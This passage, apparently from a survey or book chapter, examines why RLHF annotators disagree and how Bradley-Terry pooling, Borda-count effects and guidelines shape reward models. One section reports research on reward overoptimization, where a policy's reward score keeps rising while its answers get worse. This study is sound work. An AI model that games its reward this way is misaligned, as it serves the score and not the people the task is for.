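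Ziegler and colleagues' figures allow a sharper test, because they cover both labelers and authors. If both groups were aiming at the same answer and the labelers missed it more often, the corrected agreement between an author and a labeler should equal the square root of the product of the corrected rates for two authors and for two labelers. For story continuations, this predicts that an author and a labeler agree 47% of the time. The actual rate was 44%, with a margin of error of five points, so noise around a shared standard is a good enough explanation.

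For summaries, the same calculation predicts 52%, and the actual rate was 38%. Labelers agreed with each other more often than they agreed with the authors. Differences in which comparisons the two groups found difficult could explain part of the gap, but the gap is large, and the paper suggests another cause. Some labelers may have mainly checked whether a summary copied its sentences from the post, as a quick way to confirm that it was accurate. The authors had told them to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying. This shortcut was a consistent difference between people, but the authors did not want the model to reflect it.

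The authors attributed some of the disagreement to the task rather than to carelessness. They wrote that choosing the best of several flawed summaries means trading one kind of flaw against another, which makes consistent labeling hard even for honest people, themselves included. They doubted that collecting more labels and averaging them would solve all the practical problems, and suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. Two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still agree that each has found a real one.

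Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers as often as they agreed with each other, which fits a shared standard much better than the results for the 2019 summaries do. This is not surprising, because the team had kept labelers partly for agreeing with the researchers. The result also doesn't rule out camps within each group. If 16% of the researchers and 16% of the labelers held the minority ranking, the agreement rates among researchers, among labelers, and between the two groups would all still be 73%.

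The same limitation affects the test in which Ouyang and colleagues trained models on four groups of labelers and had them predict the choices of a fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the training groups to 69.6% on the fifth. The team took the small drop as evidence that their models generalize to new labelers. But each group had about eight people, and a minority spread evenly across the groups would cause no drop. The model would learn the majority's ranking and be equally wrong about the minority in every group. The test shows that the groups' average preferences were similar, which is what a team needs to know if it wants to serve the average labeler.

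At Anthropic, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' choices. Bai and colleagues report this without explaining it, but averaging would produce it if part of the disagreement were noise, because a model that predicts the crowd's usual choice leaves out individual slips. The remaining disagreement could still reflect different ideas of helpfulness, since the team largely let the crowdworkers define it.

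### Reading the comparisons that split people

Zhang and colleagues, whose necklace question Ruth and Tomas have been judging, later examined what people were disagreeing about. They used two datasets in which several people had labeled every comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five annotators each. Its annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between scores.

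"Diverging Preferences" counts a comparison as diverging if annotators favored different responses, excluding cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

A split on 39% of comparisons is no worse than 73% agreement, because more annotators means more chances for someone to dissent. Four people from the slipping group or from the two camps would disagree on about 50% of comparisons, and four from the coin-flipping group on about 47%. Chance-corrected agreement, with large disagreements weighted more heavily, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

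To find causes, the team read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and drew up ten categories. A comparison could have several causes. Three team members then independently sorted 50 new comparisons from each dataset, with moderate agreement (a kappa of just under 0.6).

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
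| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The remaining categories also concern refusals, including whether the assistant should have declined a request. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and should not be treated as simple noise.

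Their evidence supports part of this conclusion. Errors in the responses played a role in at most a quarter of the sampled disagreements, so most were not cases where one annotator caught a mistake that another missed. But the researchers assigned the causes by reading the responses, and nobody asked the annotators why they made their choices or whether they would make them again. Length is the obvious explanation for a split over the two necklace answers, but it would look just as obvious if all four annotators had liked both answers equally and picked at random. The study shows that many disagreements have an understandable subject, but showing that Ruth has a stable preference about that subject would require looking at her other choices.

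The same paper tested whether reward models' scores reflect disagreement among annotators. The team trained models on each dataset, starting from a language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 new comparisons from the same dataset. One type of model predicted scores on HelpSteer2's scale of 1 to 5. When trained on annotators' combined scores, it predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses if no annotator had rejected the majority's choice. The average gap was still 1.22 when annotators had diverged, 1.34 when they had strong opposite preferences, and 0.86 even when most called the comparison a tie.

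Opposite labels from Ruth and Tomas pull the scores to a tie only if the model trained on that comparison with both labels. On new comparisons, the model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree, and these models mostly did not. Keeping every annotator's label instead of combining them made the models less decisive overall, but they still treated comparisons that divided annotators much like those on which annotators agreed.

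The failure was avoidable. The researchers also used all the labels to train models that predict a range of possible rewards for each response. These models were better at telling comparisons on which annotators disagreed from those on which they agreed, scoring 0.16 higher on AUROC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Disagreement can therefore be partly predicted from the prompt and responses, which would be impossible if annotators made mistakes equally often on every comparison. This finding is consistent both with annotators choosing at random on recognizable kinds of comparison and with lasting differences in their tastes.

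### People who contradict themselves

A third possibility, besides slips and stable differences, is that an annotator has no settled preference to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) borrow this idea from survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions again, their answers often had little relation to their earlier ones. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Later work showed that people also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

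Similar behavior appears in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, one person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The average difference was 35 points. One annotator gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

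The researchers sorted the cases by what they thought had gone wrong. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases, including the greeting. In 14, including the Kanye West question, the annotator seemed to have constructed a preference by weighing different considerations each time. Four looked like carelessness or confusion about the task, and one like real but unsettled views. The researchers decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, which helps explain why they put all 18 cases of generic small talk in the no-preference category.

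These cases show that some annotators contradict themselves badly, but not how often, because the cases were selected for inconsistency. The paper's frequency estimates vary too much to answer that question. The main analysis found gaps of 15 points or more in 20% of 683 pairs of near-identical items rated by the same person. An appendix using the same similarity threshold reports 55% of about 44,000 pairs.

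Two features of the data also make the contradictions look worse than they would be in RLHF. The matched ratings share a prompt, response and model but not necessarily the earlier conversation, and a polite reply to "thank you" may deserve a different score after good advice than after bad. More importantly, the data are scores rather than choices between responses. Someone who gives an answer 87 on Monday and 54 on Friday might still prefer it to the same alternative on both days, and a comparison between the two answers would then show no contradiction.

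A second dataset, PluriHarms, comes closer to testing this. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The authors picked three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent apart from wording, and a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. In four other pairs, the authors considered one prompt more harmful, but people rated the other one higher by more than 15 points in 8% of cases. Such a reversal would matter in a comparison, but identifying it depends on a single researcher's judgment of which prompt is worse.

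In the paper, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The counts are smaller in an appendix simulation with five annotators per prompt, where using only the more consistent half of annotators flipped 17 verdicts and using only the less consistent half flipped 11.

The paper measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of prompts. It did not ask anyone the same question twice. By this measure, someone who rates every privacy prompt harmful looks very consistent, while someone who rates only some of them harmful looks inconsistent, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. "Consistent" annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which the paper interprets as a bias introduced by unstable judgments.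 The gap could equally be a stable difference between strict and lenient people. In that case, the filter removes the lenient annotators, and we would expect some verdicts to flip because a group with its own view has been excluded.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable answer can still be worth learning from. An annotator who would choose one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and training on that is often reasonable. They worry more about choices that depend on irrelevant features, such as wording or the order of the options. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest stress as another possible influence. They have not measured its effect, but they point out that if the same working conditions shift many annotators in one direction, averaging will not remove the shift.

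### Following three psychiatrists

Among these studies, the clearest evidence of stable differences between raters comes from following individuals across many items. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. They first spent 90 minutes practicing together and discussing their differences. Each then rated every response on eight qualities, using a five-point scale with written descriptions.

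The raters still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses themselves rather than from the raters or from error. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, below the common minimum of 0.40. Disagreement was lowest on responses about attention deficit disorder and among the highest on those about suicide, where a clear standard would matter most.

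The individual records showed that the disagreement was not random error, which a single low correlation could not have shown. One psychiatrist, rating whether each response was clear about the limits of an AI system, gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In 163 of the 170 cases where a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave a 2.

In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist said that to earn a high score, the chatbot had to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Both applied their standards consistently, so an average score of 3 would describe neither one's opinion.

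Part of this difference would disappear if the psychiatrists compared two responses, because a rater's general harshness would affect both. They could still disagree about which response was better. If one contains the reminder and the other is warmer but leaves it out, the two psychiatrists could well choose differently each time. The researchers also found that one psychiatrist's scores for empathy and for clear limits rose and fell together closely (a correlation of 0.90), while another's were nearly unrelated (0.05). This suggests that they differed in how they weighed the qualities as well as in how they used the scale.

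The study covered only three specialists in a field with rival schools of thought, so it is weak evidence of how common such differences were among 40 contractors ranking summaries, stories and answers to customers' questions. It does show that these differences can persist despite training and a shared rubric, and that a team can find them by looking at each person's record.

### The price of finding out

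Repeating some questions would have been cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items again, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example of a \$5,000 labeling job, repeating 5% adds \$250.

For InstructGPT, repeating 5% of the 33,000 rankings would have added about 1,650, or roughly 40 per contractor. Even counting only one choice from each ranking, the team could have estimated, to within about two percentage points, how often labelers agreed with themselves. They could then have compared that rate with the 72.6% agreement between labelers to calculate how much of the disagreement was stable.

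## Disagreement modeled as random error

None of the five teams reported how much of its annotators' disagreement was stable, but all of them used a loss based on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response one score and attributes every choice of the lower-scoring response to chance. This assumption was nearly correct in the setting where it was first used.

### Tasks with a known reward

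Christiano and colleagues tested their method mostly on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games, each with a programmed reward. They hid this reward from the learning agent but used it to check how well the agent had learned. They also built a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with more reward. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. When a contractor and the synthetic judge chose differently, the programmed reward gave the researchers a clear standard for calling the contractor's choice an error.

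They also added a second kind of error to the model. Bradley-Terry allows for mistakes on close calls, but predicts that mistakes almost disappear as the gap between scores grows. At a gap of 10 points, a person should pick the lower-scoring clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. Real people slip more often than that, however obvious the answer. The researchers therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person responds uniformly at random. If $d$ is the difference between two clips' predicted rewards, the probability of preferring the first becomes:

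$$P = 0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$$

This probability stays between 5% and 95%, which limits the influence of surprising labels. Under the plain formula, a label that contradicts a gap of 10 points adds about 10 to the loss and keeps pulling the scores together. With the extra term, it adds at most 3, and its pull shrinks almost to zero as the gap widens.

The random-response term makes sense if surprising labels are mistakes, but it would also discount the views of a minority. If 16% of labels on a comparison favor the other clip, including the term raises the best-fitting reward gap between the clips from 1.7 points to 2.0. If only 5% do, random responses account for all of them, and the labels put no upper limit on the gap.

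Even with a known reward, people's departures from it were not all random. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues listed possible causes, including labeling errors, "inconsistency between different contractors labeling the same run", and contractors' uneven pace, but did not measure each one separately. On two other tasks, human labels did better than the programmed reward. Contractors judging a simulated ant had instructions to prefer it upright, which apparently helped it learn. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, which was more useful to the agent than the game's own reward. In both cases, people departed from the reward in a consistent direction.

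The researchers also taught behaviors that had no programmed reward, such as a robot's backflip, which took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They gave this feedback themselves, so the paper has no experiment in which several contractors, perhaps with different ideas of a good backflip, together defined the goal.

### The same loss for stories and summaries

Ziegler and colleagues applied this approach to language two years later. They dropped the 10% term but kept one score for all labelers, without separately justifying it. They no longer had a programmed reward to check the labels against. They wrote that their queries "do not have unambiguous ground truth", especially when the responses are similar, as they often are when one model writes all of them. They expected significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent.

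"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" puts "noise" in quotation marks where it questions whether averaging more labels would be enough. Ambiguity in the labeling task also made careless labelers hard to spot quickly, because honest labelers could give surprising answers too.

Quality control in these pipelines relied on examples with right answers. Scale AI had a few trusted labelers judge a large set of examples and kept the ones that several of them agreed on. It then hid these examples in freelancers' ordinary work as tests and removed freelancers who did badly. This is a reasonable way to catch people who aren't reading, but it tested them only on examples with a consensus, and the reward model also learned from examples where labelers disagreed.

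Ziegler and colleagues also ran a language version of the synthetic judge. They trained a classifier to tell positive product reviews from negative ones, then had it compare story continuations and always choose the one it scored as more positive. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, their method did nearly as well as training on the classifier's scores directly. The test confirmed that the method can recover a single score that generates every label, but it could not show what the method recovers when labelers would score the same text differently.

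The assumption carried over to direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model but uses the same Bradley-Terry formula. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, note that both RLHF and DPO often still assume that all annotators have the same preferences.

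### Disagreement as a coin flip

Researchers who replaced human labelers with models to study RLHF cheaply had to decide how to imitate disagreement. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li et al., 2023) created 13 simulated annotators by giving several OpenAI models different prompts, then reversed a random 25% of their choices. The 13 annotators represented differences between people, and the reversals represented each person's inconsistency.

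They used this setup to study overoptimization, in which a policy's reward score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. They trained reward models on labels from crowdworkers, from the noisy simulated pool, and from a single GPT-4 prompt, then optimized a policy against each one with increasing force. The policy's answers improved and then got worse with the crowdworkers and the noisy pool, but kept improving with the single prompt.

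Dubois and colleagues suggest that variability among labels makes the reward model less accurate, and so easier to exploit. They measured variability by how often one label differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 35% for crowdworkers, 43% for the noisy pool, 26% for the same pool without reversals, and 10% for the single prompt. By removing parts of the simulation, they found that the random reversals caused most of the overoptimization.

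This gives some support to treating disagreement as noise, at least when predicting how far a team can safely optimize. However, the 13 simulated annotators differed mostly in their underlying model and prompt, which may poorly imitate people with different tastes. The researchers also scored each policy by the pool's overall verdict, so a policy that pleased most of the annotators and consistently failed the rest could score well.

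Another of their results suggests that human variability is more useful than random reversals. Crowdworkers compared the trained policies' answers with those of an older OpenAI model. They preferred the policy trained on crowdworkers' labels 55% of the time, the one trained on the single GPT-4 prompt 50%, and the one trained on the noisy pool 43%. The starting model, before any training on comparisons, scored 44%. The crowdworkers' labels were much less consistent than GPT-4's but produced a better policy, though part of that advantage may exist because crowdworkers were also the judges.

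*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) used an even simpler model of disagreement. A large reward model chose between responses in place of people, and the researchers reversed 25% of its choices. They based this figure on published agreement rates of 60–75%, including those of Stiennon and Ziegler. But this treats a disagreement rate as an error rate. If two labelers err independently, each on 25% of comparisons, they agree only 62.5% of the time. They would agree 75% of the time if each erred on about 15%.

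The random reversals are also equally likely on every comparison and are not tied to particular annotators, so they cannot represent a group that consistently wants something else. The large reward model that defined the right answers came from AlpacaFarm, which had trained it on the pooled choices of its crowdworkers. The setup therefore treated a compromise between people as the truth and counted disagreement with it as error.

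Coste and colleagues found that training several reward models and optimizing a combination of their scores reduced overoptimization. When they picked the best of many sampled answers, the final quality was up to about 30% higher without reversed labels and about 75% higher with them. These results are useful for noisy labels, but they may not carry over to divided annotators, because all the reward models learned from the same pooled data and could all favor the majority's preference.

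### When the errors cancel

Random reversals do not change the ranking. If people choose the better response with probability $p$, reversing a quarter of their choices at random changes this to $0.25+0.5p$, which is still above one half whenever $p$ is. A team can still recover the original order, but it needs more labels to do so.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a more general version. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, including a momentary lapse or the annotator's identity. Let $\bar u(a)$ be the average value of response $a$ over all hidden contexts, and $\epsilon(a)$ the departure from that average in a particular judgment. Suppose the departures for different responses are independent and follow the same distribution, with enough spread that small differences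 in average value affect some choices. The pooled score then ranks responses in order of their average values. The probability that $a$ beats $b$ depends only on the gap $\bar u(a)-\bar u(b)$, and exceeds one half whenever $a$ has the higher average.

This is the strongest case for handling disagreement by pooling, and it holds even when annotators are not making mistakes. Ruth and Tomas may have lasting differences in taste. As long as their tastes vary across responses without a pattern, the pooled model still finds the average ranking.

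The conditions fail when tastes have a pattern. If Ruth likes long answers, she values them all more than the average annotator does, so her departures from the average are not independent. If a blunt refusal divides people more than a polite greeting does, the departures do not follow the same distribution. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' samples, so at least the first failure is probably common in chat data.

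Stiennon and colleagues gained nothing by dropping low-agreement workers or low-confidence labels, which is indirect evidence about how serious such failures were. If the low-agreement workers had wanted the opposite of what the others wanted, removing them should have made the remaining choices easier to predict. They seem instead to have provided mostly useful information with more errors, as the random-error model predicts. But this test could miss narrower disagreements. A worker who disagrees with the others only about length still provides useful information about accuracy and clarity, which could outweigh the harm from the disagreement.

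### Seventy against thirty

When tastes have a pattern, pooling annotators' choices can rank answers differently than their average scores would. In a simplified necklace question, suppose 70% of annotators are like Tomas and prefer the short answer, A, by 1 unit, while the other 30% are like Ruth and prefer the long answer, B, by 4 units. If everyone follows the Bradley-Terry formula with their own scores, Tomas picks A about 73% of the time and Ruth picks B about 98% of the time.

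Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, write the population's choices as an average of the groups' probabilities. Here that gives:

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-4)\approx 0.512+0.005=0.517$$

A pooled reward model fits this with a gap of $\ln(0.517/0.483)\approx 0.069$ in favor of A. The average of the annotators' own scores points the other way:

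$$0.7\times 1-0.3\times 4=-0.5$$

On average, people value B half a unit more than A. A policy that always gives the higher-scoring answer gives everybody A.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes standard RLHF as simply averaging over people's differences. More exactly, pooling averages people's choices, and the logistic function limits how much a strong preference can affect a choice. If Ruth's group preferred B by 40 units instead of 4, the pooled probability for A would fall only from 0.517 to 0.512, and A would still win.

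Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case. A company trains a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, and most of its customers come from high-income families. These customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who qualify, but they are outnumbered, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

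Collecting more labels would reduce random error but would not fix this problem. A second population in which everyone prefers A by 0.069 units would also choose A 51.7% of the time, so its comparisons would look exactly like those of the divided population. By average score, the right answer is A for the second population and B for the divided one, but no method can tell from anonymous comparisons of these two answers which population produced them. Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. both prove general versions of this result.

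Checking the reward model's predictions would not reveal the problem either. Bai and colleagues found that the probabilities from their helpfulness model closely matched how often crowdworkers chose each reply. They concluded that people well represented by their crowdworkers would prefer a higher-scoring policy at a predictable rate. The pooled model in the example passes the same test perfectly, since it predicts that 51.7% of choices will favor A, and 51.7% do. A well-calibrated score measures how often people choose a response, but it doesn't measure how much the response matters to them.

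*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the pooled score as the utility function of a "mythical" representative user. It measures the loss in average utility from serving this user as distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility. If A has a utility of 1 for Tomas's group and 0 for Ruth's, and B has a utility of 4 for Ruth's group and 0 for Tomas's, always giving A yields an average of 0.7 and always giving B yields 1.2. The distortion of always giving A is therefore 1.2/0.7, or about 1.7.

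Whether a team should want the average score is debatable, but Shirali and colleagues give a technical argument for it. Adding a constant to all of one person's scores changes none of their choices, so a team cannot learn anyone's zero point from comparisons. A rule such as maximizing the score of the least satisfied person depends on those zero points, so it could pick different winners from the same data. They show that, under mild assumptions, only weighted sums avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural choice.

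Treating Ruth's 4 units as four times Tomas's 1 is questionable because, under Bradley-Terry, the units describe how consistently someone chooses, and Ruth may just be more careful than Tomas. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The example therefore shows that pooling does not compute the average, but this is a failure only if the units measure something like benefit.

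### Pooling as an election

With only two responses, the pooled score is higher for whichever one people choose more often. With more responses, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below them. For RLHF, Siththaranjan and colleagues define a response's Borda count as its average probability of beating the other responses.

They prove that the pooled scores rank responses in the same order as their Borda counts if the team has unlimited data, every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and the model can give each response any score. A small penalty on large scores ensures that a best fit exists.

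The reason lies in what the loss does at its minimum. Raising or lowering the score of response $a$ no longer helps once the model predicts as many wins for $a$ as it actually gets. Ignoring the small penalty, this means:

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)=\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

The left side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with more total wins must have a higher score. The total does not show which annotators preferred the response or how much they cared.

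Shirali and colleagues give an example with summaries of three lengths. One third of people strongly favor long summaries, one third strongly favor short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from people who favor long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Score from people who favor short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Score from people who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
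| Average score | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score but narrowly wins the election, because two of the three groups prefer it in each comparison. Nobody strongly favors it. If a policy always gave the highest-scoring response, everyone would get a medium summary.

In practice, none of the three conditions holds exactly. Teams have limited data, and a reward model estimates the score of one response partly from what it learned about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore checked the result by fitting a model to artificial data. Each option was a number from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 was worth its number to everyone, while one above 0.8 was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The average value rises steadily from 0 to 1, but the fitted scores followed the Borda count, which drops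 sharply at 0.8, where options start losing half of their comparisons.

They also tested pooling on Anthropic's data, in which some crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful reply and others had identified the more harmful one. They trained one reward model on each set of labels and one on both. Then they gave each model pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick an assistant into causing harm. The helpfulness model scored the harmful reply higher in 52% of pairs, the harmlessness model in 4%, and the combined model in 25%. On ordinary questions, the combined model predicted the more helpful reply 68% of the time, compared with 73% for the helpfulness model and 50% for the harmlessness model.

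The pooled score was a compromise between two standards. Bai and colleagues had found a milder sign of the same problem when mixing the two kinds of label made their model's predictions slightly underconfident. But these crowdworkers disagreed because they had different instructions, and the prompt often shows which standard applies. Differences in taste should be harder for a pooled model to separate, because a prompt about a necklace doesn't show whether Ruth or Tomas will judge the answers.

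### The choice of comparisons

When annotators would score responses differently, the choice of which responses to compare can change which one ranks highest, because a response's total wins depend on which others it is compared with. If all annotators shared the same scores, that choice would affect only how quickly a team learned the scores.

Shirali and colleagues show this with three responses, here called X, Y and Z. Half of the annotators give them scores of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average, at 5, followed by X at 4.5 and Z at 4. Y also beats X in 50.2% of comparisons. But X beats Z 57.5% of the time, while Y beats Z only 52.0% of the time, because half of the annotators like Y even less than Z. Comparisons with Z therefore help X more than Y. When X and Y are sampled equally often, Y gets the highest pooled score if Z makes up 2% of the sampled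 responses, but X gets it if Z makes up 4%.

No one has changed their mind, and Y still has the best average. The reversal would occur even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues derive this result for DPO but note that the same reasoning applies to reward models.

They found a similar reversal in a real survey, in which about 5,100 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car. From the answers, they inferred scores for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. The average score favored "not at all likely". A moderate change in how often each option appeared changed the Borda winner. The researchers chose this question, and survey answers aren't rival responses to a prompt, so the result shows only that real divisions of opinion can produce this instability.

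The RLHF teams did not choose their comparisons with this problem in mind. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and selected the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. This is a sensible way to learn a single score faster, but in their tests it sometimes did worse than random selection. Stiennon and colleagues sampled summaries from whichever models seemed best at the time, without a systematic plan. Bai and colleagues' weekly updates changed which replies were compared with each other. The reversals above depend on narrow margins, so these decisions may have affected few rankings, but none of the teams tested this.

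### More labels, more votes

Pooling gives equal weight to each label rather than each person, so an annotator who gives ten times as many labels has ten times as much influence. About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's early data, an average of about 4% each. If another 80 people supplied the rest, each would have contributed an average of 0.25%, one sixteenth as much. Thirteen of the 20 most active workers would then supply 52% of the labels, enough to outvote the other 87 people if everyone chose consistently.

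Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight, however strongly a crowdworker had preferred one reply. A crowdworker with mild preferences in 300 comparisons would therefore count for more than one with strong preferences in 100. Most of the data came from crowdworkers paid by the task, so those who worked faster had more influence and earned more.

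How much an annotator labels at a given time can also affect which material is judged by their taste. Christiano and colleagues noticed that contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate labels on a narrow range of situations. If Ruth does most of the labeling in the week when a new model starts writing longer answers, her preferences will largely determine how the reward model scores those answers.

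A team could give annotators equal influence by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its annotator gave. The right choice depends on why annotators disagree. If they share one ranking and make independent errors, equal influence wastes data. In the example with 100 people, it would make the estimates as noisy as if the team had thrown away more than two thirds of its labels. If annotators want different things, counting every label equally gives the fastest workers the most influence over the result.

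## Written guidelines and the target the designers had in mind

Whether Ruth makes a mistake when she picks the long answer about the necklace depends on what the team hired her to do. If her job is to report what she likes, she can hardly get it wrong. If her job is to pick what the researchers would have picked, and they like short answers, she has made an error, even if she would make the same choice every time. Hiring annotators to stand in for the researchers leads to a principled argument for pooling:

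1. The designers have a target. For any two responses, there is one they would choose if they considered the matter properly.
2. They cannot judge tens of thousands of comparisons themselves, so they hire annotators to apply the target for them.
3. An annotator who chooses the other response has therefore made an error, whether out of carelessness or because of a different taste.
4. The team should fit one score to everybody's labels, because the errors tell it nothing it wants to know.

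This argument would be just as strong if labels were free and records were complete. Its first three steps also don't require disagreement to be random, because a lasting difference in taste counts as an error, just as an accidental mistake does.

### Asking for a view or applying one

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own beliefs, as they would in a survey. A researcher studying how views of hate speech differ needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a single belief set out in guidelines. A social media company training a filter needs these labels because they have to follow its content policy. Such policies can be very detailed, and Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines.

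Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement among annotators shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines need work, and the team should fix whichever it is. Under descriptive annotation, disagreement may be what the team wants to learn about, and a majority vote would discard it. Röttger and colleagues thought that most creators of language datasets had chosen neither approach, so their labels didn't capture the range of people's beliefs or reflect one belief consistently.

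In an experiment to show the contrast, 60 annotators, randomly divided into three groups of 20, all labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | none | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
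| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance, like the corrected agreement in the earlier table of RLHF projects. The descriptive group's raw agreement of 73.9% is close to InstructGPT's 72.6%, but its corrected score is only 0.20, compared with 0.45 for InstructGPT. The group's two figures imply that its members would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, which happens when around four labels in five are the same.

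Detailed guidelines reduced disagreement from about 26% of judgments to 6%. The detail clearly mattered, because rewording the question and adding a definition for the control group did not reduce disagreement. Members of the control group also disagreed on much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that people rely on their own views when instructions lack detail.

These results support the idea that annotators can set their tastes aside, but high agreement shows only that the 20 people read the guidelines the same way. They could all have read a badly written rule in a way its writers never intended. Rules are also easier to write for a yes-or-no question about one property than for a choice between two answers that differ in many ways.

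### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne asks why designers should care what an annotator chose, and finds three possible answers. In the extension model, annotators extend the designers' judgment to new cases by trying to answer as the designers would, so the designers have no reason to keep a label they dislike. In the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't, either about a fact or about what their community believes or prefers. In the authority model, annotators are entitled to decide because they represent the public, as a "mini-legislature" would. Coyne thinks this model would require the annotators to be a random or otherwise representative group, and the designers to agree to accept their decisions.

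Each model has consequences for how a team should run its pipeline:

| What annotators provide | Whom to hire | How to check labels | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | people who judge as the designers do | compare with the designers' labels and with each other | treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | people with relevant knowledge | compare annotators with each other | usually settle it by majority |
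| Evidence about preferences | a representative group, or good judges of their community | avoid both comparisons | keep the proportions |
| Authority | a random, representative group | avoid both comparisons | decide what would be fair |

The four-step argument belongs to the extension model, which gives the best support for pooling annotators' judgments. Coyne places all three OpenAI language projects under this model and Anthropic's under the evidence model. One of Coyne's examples of the authority model is jury learning, a 2022 method that models each annotator separately and lets the person using the system choose whose judgments count and in what proportions.

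Coyne based this sorting mainly on how the teams described their work. The details of hiring, training and checking show how closely each project followed the argument.

### A target lost on the way to the labelers

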